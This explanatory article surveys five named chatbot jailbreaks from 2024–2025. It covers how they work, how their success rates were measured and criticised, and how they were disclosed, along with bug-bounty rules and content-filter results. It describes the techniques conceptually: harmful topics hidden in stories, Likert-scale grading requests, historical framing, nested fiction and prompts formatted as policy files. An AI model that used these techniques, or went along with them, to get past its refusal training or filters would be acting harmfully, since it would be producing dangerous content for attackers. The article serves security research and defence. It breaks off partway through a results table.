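# Five named jailbreaks of AI chatbots, 2024–2025: Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge, Time Bandit, Policy Puppetry and Echo Chamber

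## What a jailbreak is, how success is counted and where one is reported

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or instructions for making weapons. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets the model to produce the content anyway. Users have swapped jailbreaks since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Security researchers later began publishing them much as they publish software flaws, with a name, a date and often a success rate. Five of the named ones came out within nine months:

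- October 2024: Deceptive Delight, from Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks.
- December 2024: Bad Likert Judge, also from Unit 42.
- January 2025: Time Bandit, from Dave Kuszmar, an independent researcher.
- April 2025: Policy Puppetry, from the AI security firm HiddenLayer.
- June 2025: Echo Chamber, from the AI security firm NeuralTrust.

Kuszmar is the only one of these who worked without a company's backing. The three firms sell protection for AI systems, so they have the staff to run large tests and a commercial reason to make the results sound alarming.

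### How developers protect a chatbot

The basic protection is refusal training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of requests and preferred replies until it declines harmful requests. Some vendors use "guardrails" for every kind of protection, but here it means only this trained refusal. A guardrail is a learned tendency and not a rule in code, so it can fail on a request that looks unlike any training example.

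Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's when they conflict. A chatbot receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and sometimes web pages or files, all as one stream of text. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems describes the typical failure, in which text from an untrusted source contradicts the system prompt and the model wrongly ranks that text higher. The hierarchy only settles conflicts. If a user asks for something dangerous and no developer instruction mentions the subject, the model relies on its refusal training instead.

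A content filter is a classifier separate from the model, usually a smaller AI system, that checks what goes into the model, what comes out, or both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter then tends to get these harmless requests through rather than dangerous ones. The drawback is that the system also turns down reasonable questions from ordinary users.

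Any of these protections can miss a harmful conversation if it checks only one message at a time. Suppose a filter gives each message a harm score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. A user sends four messages that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and all four pass. But the last message might ask for more detail on something in the model's previous reply, and the message alone doesn't show what that something is. A jailbreak spread over several messages like this is called a multi-turn attack, and all five named jailbreaks except Policy Puppetry are of this type. It helps to score the whole conversation, or to score each answer before the user sees it, since the harmful content must eventually appear in an answer.

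### Jailbreak and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants to get an answer from the model. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that a model will process for someone else. For example, an email assistant might open a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The victim is the user, who did nothing unusual.

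Vendors and reporters often blur jailbreaks and prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak* (2024) describes researchers getting round a chatbot's refusals "through the use of prompt injection", but mentions no third party. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker, a description that fits most jailbreaks. Rewards depend on the difference. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) accepts reports of outside text hijacking a user's AI agent if the attack works at least 50% of the time, but excludes jailbreaks.

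### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The hard part is deciding what counts as a success or an attempt.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher has 100 harmful requests and an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge rates each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (complete, usable instructions). The researcher first sends all 100 requests plainly, then sends each one again using the jailbreak.

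| Invented test | Successful requests out of 100 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, score of 3 or more counts | 10 | 10% |
| Jailbreak, score of 3 or more counts | 50 | 50% |
| Jailbreak, score of 4 or more counts | 20 | 20% |
| Jailbreak, score of 4 or more counts, five tries each | 20 to 67 | 20% to 67% |
| Jailbreak, score of 4 or more counts, one try, filters on | 2 | 2% |

Making the judge's threshold one point stricter lowers the success rate from 50% to 20%. At the looser threshold, the jailbreak's success rate is 40 percentage points above the baseline set by the plain requests. If a weaker model already answered 45 of the plain requests, the same 50% would be little evidence that the jailbreak worked.

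Retries can raise the ASR. If every request has a 20% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If instead 20 of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do, the figure stays at 20%. Real requests fall somewhere between. The researcher could also divide successes by tries instead of requests, which keeps the ASR at about 20% however many tries each request gets. The per-request figure matters more to an attacker who needs only one good answer.

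The last row assumes a filter that stops nine in ten otherwise successful jailbreaks, which is a reasonable assumption. Anthropic reported that the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules, cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. An ASR measured on a model without filters can therefore be a very poor guide to the ASR of the product that the public uses.

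Real thresholds vary as much as those in the invented test. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of those filters, it gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten in detail. Someone who got nine answers would fail under that rule, but would have a 90% success rate if each question were counted separately.

### Where a jailbreak can go

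Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to the company that runs the model or to a coordinator, sell it to a third party, or publish it.

Mozilla's 0DIN, a third-party buyer, opened in June 2024 as a bounty programme for flaws in AI models. It offers up to $15,000 for critical findings, though SecurityWeek could not establish how much it would pay for an ordinary jailbreak. Contests also offer money. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

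The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which relays vulnerability reports to companies and publishes notes on them. It practises coordinated disclosure, which means telling the company first and the public after an agreed or fixed delay. According to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), OpenAI received notice of Time Bandit on 16 December 2024, 45 days before the note came out. Someone who publishes a jailbreak in a blog post does not have to wait and gets credit immediately, but the company gets no warning unless the author chooses to write to it first.

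Reporting a jailbreak directly to the company seldom earns money, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their general bounties.

OpenAI's public safety programme dates from March 2026. It excludes jailbreaks, as well as general bypasses of content policy that have no demonstrable safety impact, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find. OpenAI also runs private campaigns on particular harms. In July 2026 it made one of these, its biology bounty, permanent and doubled the reward, from $25,000 to $50,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a preset biosafety challenge (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Conventional security flaws can earn more. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) put the base reward for an exceptional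 critical finding at up to $100,000.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its main bounty policy, as of May 2026, excludes jailbreaks and directs them to a separate email address, with enough detail for staff to replicate them. The policy also asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability to anyone without Anthropic's written permission. It is unclear whether this rule covers jailbreaks sent to the other address, because the programme is for flaws in infrastructure and code. Anthropic has also run narrower programmes that accept jailbreaks. In 2025 it opened a bounty with HackerOne for universal jailbreaks of filters it had not yet deployed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that another HackerOne programme followed in mid-2026, for cybersecurity jailbreaks of the Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic's announcement of that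 programme did not specify a reward.

Google started a dedicated AI bug bounty in October 2025 that excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and what it calls alignment issues. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying it did not believe a bounty was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google wants users to report those through each product's feedback tools. It does pay for attacks that harm a victim, such as by altering an account or leaking data. The top base reward is $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

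Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant pays from $250 to $30,000. Microsoft says content issues typically earn nothing, though researchers can still report them through its security portal. It directs reports of flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so someone who finds a Copilot jailbreak may first have to work out which company's model failed. OpenAI's public programme also excludes jailbreaks.

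### Why jailbreaks fit badly into a system built for software bugs

A conventional software flaw sits in particular code, in particular versions of a program. The company fixes the code and numbers the new version, so customers can check whether they have it. Model safety issues, by contrast, "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", OpenAI said when it opened its first bounty in 2023, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI's 2026 rules keep much the same test. A flaw outside the listed categories may earn a reward only if it opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

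An episode in June 2026 shows what a fix looks like in practice. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but misses a small share. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, an increase Anthropic knew about and accepted.

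Outsiders have trouble telling whether a jailbreak has been fixed, because the company hosts the model and can change it, or the filters around it, without announcing anything. In 2024 SecurityWeek tried a jailbreak that a Mozilla manager had published through 0DIN, could not reproduce it, and took this as a sign that OpenAI had patched it. That may well be right, but an unpatched jailbreak that succeeds on 20% of attempts will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

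Jailbreaks also have no agreed scale of severity like software security's Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In mid-2026, Anthropic published an early draft of one, limited to cybersecurity and running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Two of these depend on circumstances outside the model. Anthropic's example is a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, that would have been serious. The same output scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

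How easy a jailbreak technique is to obtain depends partly on the person who reports it. A technique scores zero for ease of access if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the top score if it is already public. A researcher who publishes a working method in a blog post can therefore raise the jailbreak's severity score.

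## Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge: Unit 42's two tests on unnamed models

Unit 42 published the first two of the five jailbreaks about two months apart and tested them in much the same way. For its main results, it switched off the content filters, ran many conversations with models it did not name, and had an LLM judge score the answers. The success rates therefore measure how often the jailbreaks overcame the models' trained refusals, without filters to block them.

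### Deceptive Delight

Deceptive Delight hides an unsafe topic among harmless ones. The user asks the model for a story that connects them all, then asks for more detail, and the model often elaborates on the unsafe topic too.

Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight* attributes this to the model's limited "attention span": it concentrates on the harmless material and overlooks the danger. None of the tests isolates this hypothesis. If harmless material distracts the model, more of it should be more distracting, but Unit 42 varied the amount and found no significant difference. Longer conversations should also strain the model's attention, yet success eventually stopped rising as conversations went on. Unit 42 attributes that to unsafe text building up until the guardrail reacts. The attack may instead work because refusal training includes few examples of a harmful subject inside a cheerful story.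 Distinguishing between these explanations would require a further comparison, such as testing the same story format without the harmless topics.

For the main test, Unit 42 wrote 40 unsafe topics in six categories: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "dangerous". It built five test cases for each topic and ran each case five times on eight models, for a total of 8,000 runs. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 5 for harm and again for quality (relevance and detail). An attempt counted as a success only if both scores were at least 3. The average attack success rate was 64.6%, against a baseline of 5.8%.

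A rise of almost 59 percentage points is far too large to be noise. But 8,000 runs are weaker evidence than they sound, because each model's 1,000 runs cover only 40 topics. If all the runs were independent, an ASR of 65% for one model would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way. If the 25 runs on each topic always came out alike, the margin would be about 15 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The baseline is low partly because Unit 42 wanted topics that most models would refuse when asked plainly.

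Violent topics had the highest attack success rate on most models, while sexual content and hate had much lower rates. Unit 42 warns that its choice of topics and how the judge rated severity may have affected these results. A typical category had only six or seven topics, so one or two easy ones could change its rate a lot.

Unit 42 calls estimates of ASR "inherently subjective" and shows that they also depend on the threshold. The rates fall sharply on every model when an answer needs full marks for both harm and quality. To justify using an LLM judge, Unit 42 cites earlier research, including a judge that agreed with the correct labels 90.7% of the time on another benchmark. It does not report checking its own judge on these stories, where the harmful content is disguised and may be harder to grade.

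### Bad Likert Judge

In Bad Likert Judge, the user asks a model to grade answers for harm on a Likert scale, a rating scale of the kind used in surveys. The user then asks for sample answers at different points on the scale, and the most harmful sample may contain what the model would otherwise refuse to write. The attack exploits what the model must have learned about harmful answers to be able to rate them.

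Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge* covers 1,440 test cases across six models and eight categories. Seven of the categories concern harmful content, such as hate, malware and weapons. The eighth is system prompt leakage, in which a user gets the model to reveal the developer's standing instructions. PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails* dates the Unit 42 post to 31 December 2024.

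| Model | ASR, all eight categories | ASR without system prompt leakage | Baseline without system prompt leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 78% | 0% |
| 2 | 72% | 82% | 1% |
| 3 | 73% | 83% | 4% |
| 4 | 74% | 85% | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | 37% | 6% |
| 6 | 77% | 88% | 59% |
| Mean | 68% | 75% | 12% |

The six model averages in the first column of percentages are Unit 42's own. The other two columns combine figures from its charts with estimates based on its category results.

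Model 5 resisted far better than the others, but not on every subject. The jailbreak succeeded against it 93% of the time on hate and only 11% on illegal activities. Model 6 already had weak guardrails. It answered 59% of the plain requests, so the jailbreak added only 28 percentage points.

System prompt leakage went from 0% to 100% on Model 1 and stayed at 0% on the other five. The failures make sense because the technique gets the model to make up an example, and a made-up system prompt reveals nothing, whereas made-up malware may still run. The 100% on Model 1 is harder to explain because a judge without the real system prompt cannot tell a leak from an invention, and Unit 42 does not describe how it checked.

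Hate was one of the hardest categories for Deceptive Delight, yet Bad Likert Judge reached success rates of 85% to 93% on it with Models 3, 5 and 6. The simplest explanation is that a guardrail's strength on a subject depends on the attack technique, but the two tests may also have covered different models.

### How far to trust the judge

This time Unit 42 checked its judge against answers that people had scored by hand. The judge's precision was 0.85, meaning that 85% of the answers it flagged as harmful really were. Its recall was 0.83, meaning that it flagged 83% of the harmful answers. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total, since 100 flagged answers would include about 85 real successes, which implies about 102 real successes overall (85 ÷ 0.83).

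The judge's misses and wrong flags cancel only when the mix of answers resembles the one in Unit 42's check. Combined with the judge's accuracy of 0.85, the figures imply that slightly under half of those answers were harmful and that the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. If plain requests produced 20 harmful answers in 1,000, the judge would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 129 of the other 980. Only about one flag in nine would be correct, and a true baseline of 2% would look like 15%. At high success rates, the judge's misses outnumber its wrong flags, so a true attack success rate of 80% would look like 69%.

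The judge does not seem to have wrongly flagged 13% of refusals in practice. If it had, Unit 42 would have been very unlikely to measure baselines of 0% in most categories for Models 1 to 5. Short refusals are easy to recognise, so the mistakes probably fall mostly on long answers that sound harmful but are too vague to use. A jailbreak produces more of those than a plain request does. These mistakes could shift a model's ASR by several points, which is enough to make the order of Models 2, 3 and 4 unreliable but not enough to raise a rate from near zero to near 80%.

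LLM judges can also refuse to give a score. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public contest to jailbreak a model protected by the company's filters, and the automatic grader refused to score about 1% of submissions. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader with fixes would have changed 0.26% of all results.

### Checking the headline figures

Unit 42's summary of Bad Likert Judge gives the average rise in attack success rate (ASR) as "more than 60%", while its results section gives it as over 75 percentage points. The second figure cannot be right for all eight categories, because the mean ASR across the six models is about 68%, and even a baseline of zero would allow a rise of only about 68 points.

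Unit 42's summary charts appear to leave out system prompt leakage, which would explain most of the confusion. Without that category, the mean attack success rate is about 75%, up about 63 points from a mean baseline of about 12%. So "over 75" looks like the success rate mislabelled as the rise, and "more than 60%" looks like the actual rise in percentage points. With all eight categories, the rise is about 58 points. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models' evaluation skills against them* gives an average success rate of 71.6%, which matches neither calculation.

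The figure for content filters has a similar problem. Unit 42 repeated the test with every available filter at its strongest setting, on both prompts and answers, and reported an average reduction of 89.2 percentage points. But the highest starting rate for any model was 87.6%, so no model's ASR could have fallen that far. SC Media describes the success rate as "reduced by 89.2%", and Unit 42 probably meant a relative reduction. That would lower the average ASR from 75% to about 8%, which would still make filters the most effective protection in either test.

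### Web products and DeepSeek

Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* tested conditions closer to those an ordinary user would meet. Researchers manually tested 17 popular chatbot and writing products, using each one's default model and leaving the company's filters in place. They tried each technique 25 times per goal on every product, and people rather than a judge model checked the answers. All 17 products could be jailbroken in some way.

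Bad Likert Judge succeeded in 45.9% of attempts to get harmful content, well below the roughly 75% it achieved without filters but far above the 8% expected with the strongest filters. Many of the products tested may have used weaker filter settings, or none. The comparison is rough, because the requests and probably the models differed. The results were current as of 10 November 2024, seven weeks before Unit 42 published the technique, so the companies had probably not trained their models to resist it.

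Unit 42 concludes that multi-turn attacks are generally better than single-turn ones at producing harmful content, but this result depends on which techniques it compared. It compared the two multi-turn attacks it considered most effective, Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo (which escalates gradually), with the average of six single-turn techniques, some of which barely worked. The best of the six, which wraps the request in fiction, succeeded 52% to 74% of the time, more often than Bad Likert Judge. An older and very well-known jailbreak called DAN ("do anything now") succeeded less than 10% of the time. Unit 42 thinks developers have since trained their models against DAN, which suggests that jailbreaks eventually become less useful once they are well known.

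In January 2025 Unit 42 tried both of its techniques, along with Crescendo, on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes obtaining phishing emails, code for recording a victim's keystrokes and a basic script for running commands on other computers. With Bad Likert Judge, the model first gave only a general overview, then provided usable detail after further questions. Unit 42 reports "significant bypass rates" but gives no rates or numbers of attempts, so the examples show that the jailbreaks can work but not how often.

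The test used a downloadable distilled model, which is a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs. Unit 42 saw no reason to think that DeepSeek's web version would respond differently. That is a big assumption, since a company can add filters to a model it hosts. In May 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area it tested. One of the attacks was a public jailbreak for the previous model that still worked unchanged.

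### How well content filters hold up

When Unit 42 tested Bad Likert Judge with content filters on, it did not count how many harmless requests the filters blocked. It did count them in a later study, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, which compared the content filters, or "guardrails", of three unnamed cloud platforms. All three platforms ran the same model with their filters at the strictest settings. Unit 42 sent them 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 single-message jailbreaks that had worked in earlier research.

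| Platform | Jailbreaks the input filter blocked | Harmless prompts the input filter blocked | Harmful answers the output filter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 9 of 14 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 13 of 14 |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 8 of 14 |

Platform 3 blocked only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but over 20 times as many harmless prompts, most of them maths questions. With the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks. That left only 14 harmful answers, too few to rank the output filters with any confidence.

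These catch rates may not carry over to new jailbreaks, since the 123 prompts came from a public benchmark. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filter models on 1,445 prompts. The best was right 85.3% of the time overall, but results differed greatly between public benchmark prompts and novel attacks.

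Some leading labs have built much stronger filters for the most dangerous subjects. In January 2026 Anthropic described two weaknesses in its earlier Constitutional Classifiers, which checked inputs and outputs separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. Anthropic's newer filters judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it. In principle this should also help against Unit 42's two jailbreaks, because both use the surrounding conversation to make a harmful passage look legitimate.

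Anthropic paid outsiders to attack both versions with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older filters and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest. These counts are small, so chance could explain the apparently large improvement. At the older rate, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

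Filters now cause ordinary users little disruption. Anthropic's newest filters flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, down from 0.38% for the original system. Even a successful jailbreak may produce a poor answer. Two attacks on the older filters reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

Government testers have still broken every system they have tried. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method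 that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

Protection also varies widely between companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its software would need to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given area. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every area tested, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. It held some attacks back, and it warns that skilled attackers would do better than its software.

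Anthropic's and FAR.AI's tests focused on weapons and hacking. Most of Unit 42's categories covered subjects such as hate, harassment and self-harm, where Davies's 10-minute figure suggests defences may be much weaker.

### Why no lab had to reply

Unit 42 explains in both posts that it could not test every model and did not want to create a false impression of any provider. The concern is reasonable, since a company whose model was tested could look worse than a competitor whose model was not. But because the models were unnamed, no lab had a public claim about its own product to confirm or dispute, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same models or find out whether newer versions do better. The only developer Unit 42 named was DeepSeek, and it published no success rates for DeepSeek's models.

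Naming the model involved can make a large difference, as the Claude Fable 5 episode shows. Anthropic's two newest models went offline within hours of Amazon's report to the US Commerce Department, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). Anthropic later published its own timeline.

Palo Alto Networks shared its findings on both jailbreaks with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange information about threats. This is different from coordinated disclosure. Members can use the findings to protect their own customers, for example by adding the jailbreaks to their filters, but only a model's developer can retrain the model it hosts. Unit 42 does not say in either post whether it contacted the developers. It may have done so privately, so the lack of a public reply is not evidence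 that the developers ignored the problem.

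## Time Bandit and Policy Puppetry: a coordinated report and a public release

Unlike Unit 42, Dave Kuszmar and HiddenLayer named the products they had jailbroken. Kuszmar spent weeks trying to warn OpenAI about Time Bandit before it became public. HiddenLayer published Policy Puppetry in a blog post that included a working prompt.

### Time Bandit

In Time Bandit, the user sets a conversation in some historical period and later turns to a forbidden subject. ChatGPT-4o would then lose track of the period and apply its rules less reliably. It could give modern technical instructions to someone supposedly living centuries ago. Reporters at BleepingComputer, a security news site, got malware code this way.

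Kuszmar found the weakness in November 2024 while doing interpretability research, which studies how AI models arrive at their answers. He noticed that the model could determine the date only by running code. In his view, the jailbreak combines this confusion about time with ambiguous questions, which make it unclear how the model's rules apply.

OpenAI referred Kuszmar to Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting security flaws. He thought the material too sensitive to give to a third party, according to Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*, a repost of BleepingComputer's article. SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* notes that OpenAI's bounty excluded jailbreaks, so the referral was unlikely to help anyway. Kuszmar also tried the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but neither helped. He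 told BleepingComputer that for weeks "it felt like I was physically being crushed to death".

In December BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI on Kuszmar's behalf, got no answer, and referred him to CERT/CC. CERT/CC notified OpenAI and published its note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. CISA, which had not helped Kuszmar directly, sponsors CERT/CC's notes.

CERT/CC also reproduced the jailbreak. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the test prompt, stated that it violated usage policies, and then answered it anyway. Most likely, a content filter deleted the prompt without stopping the model from answering. If so, OpenAI already had a filter that could recognise the attack, and part of the remedy was the ordinary engineering work of making that filter block the reply too.

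CERT/CC's test shows that the jailbreak was repeatable, but not how reliable it was, because CERT/CC gives no number of attempts or success rate. The test is still better evidence than a researcher's own report. One version of the attack did not require the user to log in, which would make it harder for OpenAI to find and ban anyone abusing it.

### Whether OpenAI fixed it

In the "Solution" section of its note, CERT/CC writes that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability" and quotes a spokesperson. This is hard to reconcile with a later part of the note, where CERT/CC lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says it has received no statement from the company.

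The "Unknown" is probably a default, since every company without a formal statement has the same status in a later CERT/CC note on other jailbreaks. OpenAI may have sent its comment as a press statement instead of filling in CERT/CC's form, because BleepingComputer received almost the same words. In it, the spokesperson thanks the researcher and says OpenAI is constantly making its models more robust, but mentions no fix for Time Bandit. The claim of mitigation therefore depends on CERT/CC, which does not describe what OpenAI changed or when.

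BleepingComputer tested the jailbreak again around the time of publication and found that it still worked. The only mitigation it noticed was that ChatGPT deleted some of the prompts, and CERT/CC had already seen this measure fail. heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that the attack now needed a few extra tricks. BleepingComputer also learned that OpenAI was still working on improvements and could not promise a full fix by a particular date.

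These accounts may not conflict. "Mitigated" can mean that an attack has become harder but still works. OpenAI could also have changed something between the test and the note. SC Media dates BleepingComputer's successful test to the morning of 30 January, and CERT/CC first released the note at 14:43 UTC that day and last revised it at 20:32.

Nobody seems to have published a retest of Time Bandit since then. The closest experiment, on newer models, is in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, December 2025). Said and Sani took 60 harmful requests and wrote each in English and Hausa, with versions in both languages about the present, the past, the future and a mixture of times. They sent every version to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, for 1,440 answers in total.

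The attack success rate was 60.0% for requests about the present and 84.4% for requests about the past. On GPT-5.1 in English, it rose from 38.3% to 83.3%. Each of those two figures comes from only 60 requests, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, but chance can't plausibly explain a 45-point gap.

The high baseline is a reason to treat the rise with some caution. Some of the requests concerned subjects such as cheating in exams, where a model may reasonably discuss what people used to do while declining to help someone do it now. Part of the rise may reflect sensible answers that the judge, another AI model, scored as unsafe. Said and Sani had two experts check 270 of the answers, but a human using the same strict rubric would also have to score such answers as unsafe.

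The experiment also raises a doubt about Kuszmar's explanation. Requests that mixed past and future succeeded 71.9% of the time, but plain questions about the past succeeded more often, even though they give a model no reason to be confused about the date. Said and Sani cite Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who had earlier found that refusal training carries over poorly from one tense to another. Time Bandit may have worked mainly because its requests sounded like history, with the confusion about time as a side effect. It's hard to be sure, because Said and Sani sent single messages, while Time Bandit takes place over a conversation.

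### Two more jailbreaks and one reply

Kuszmar soon reported another jailbreak, "Inception", which places one fictional scenario inside another. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on 25 April as note VU#667211, covers Inception and a technique from Jacob Liddle that starts by asking the model how it should not reply. The note lists eight services as vulnerable to Inception, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and seven of them as vulnerable to Liddle's technique. Almost identical wording worked on every affected service.

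CERT/CC calls the two jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thinks the risk is higher because so many services share the weakness. This is a fair assessment, because one successful conversation may give a user little they couldn't find with a determined search, but when a prompt works on every service, customers can't switch to a safer one.

CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March, 50 days before publication. Meta had 38 days' notice, and X, which CERT/CC lists as the company behind Grok, had 17. Microsoft is not in the list of companies, although its Copilot is listed among the affected services.

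DeepSeek was the only company with a published reply. The example it received apparently included what looked like the model's system prompt and internal settings. DeepSeek answered that the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked. It called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected".

DeepSeek's point about the leak is plausible, since a model can easily make up a system prompt. But DeepSeek concedes in its reply that the jailbreak worked, so "Not Affected" is true only of the supposed leak. CERT/CC's description of the problem includes DeepSeek among the affected services.

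Whether the flaw counts as architectural depends on what needs fixing. DeepSeek is right that nobody had broken into its systems. CERT/CC also has a point, because eight services from different companies are unlikely to share a bug in their code, but they all use refusal training.

CERT/CC shows no statement from the other six companies on its list: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X. It nevertheless writes that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services. Some may have replied privately, but readers can't find out which services changed. Kuszmar has since moved on from individual fixes, and in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) calls for companies to slow deployment and be more open while researchers study the safety of language models on a large scale.

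### Policy Puppetry

HiddenLayer announced Policy Puppetry on 24 April 2025, a day before CERT/CC's second note. Like the note, the announcement described a prompt that worked on many companies' models with little or no change. CERT/CC considered the severity low, but HiddenLayer wrote that anyone with a keyboard could now have "complete control over any model".

Policy Puppetry makes a user's message look like a configuration file, structured text that sets what a program may and may not do. A chatbot can mistake the message for its own rules because both arrive in the same stream of text. In HiddenLayer's first demonstration, a healthcare chatbot's system prompt told it never to give medical advice, but a message written like a policy file got it to give a treatment plan.

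That is a failure of the instruction hierarchy. Getting instructions for a weapon also requires overcoming refusal training, so McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, added role-play and disguised wording, which were both already well known. The post has no test that separates the effects of the three techniques, such as running the same role-play and disguised wording without the policy format, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the new policy format.

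Later research makes HiddenLayer's account of the policy format more plausible. Markers in the text show which parts come from the developer and which from the user. In training, the writing style nearly always matches the markers, so a model can learn to go by style instead. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) looked for this inside models. It put identical passages inside each kind of marker and used the results to build probes, simple tools that detect which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. When the style and the marker disagreed, the probes usually detected the role that matched the style. The paper is about prompt injection, so it supports HiddenLayer's explanation only indirectly.

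### How universal is universal?

HiddenLayer claims that Policy Puppetry is both "universal", meaning it can extract any kind of harmful content from a particular model, and "transferable", meaning it works across models. The evidence is a table of 21 models in which every entry in the "Effective" column is "Yes".

| Developer | Models tested | Effective unchanged | Effective after "minor adjustments" |
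|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Microsoft, Mistral and Qwen | 1 each | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 18 | 3 |

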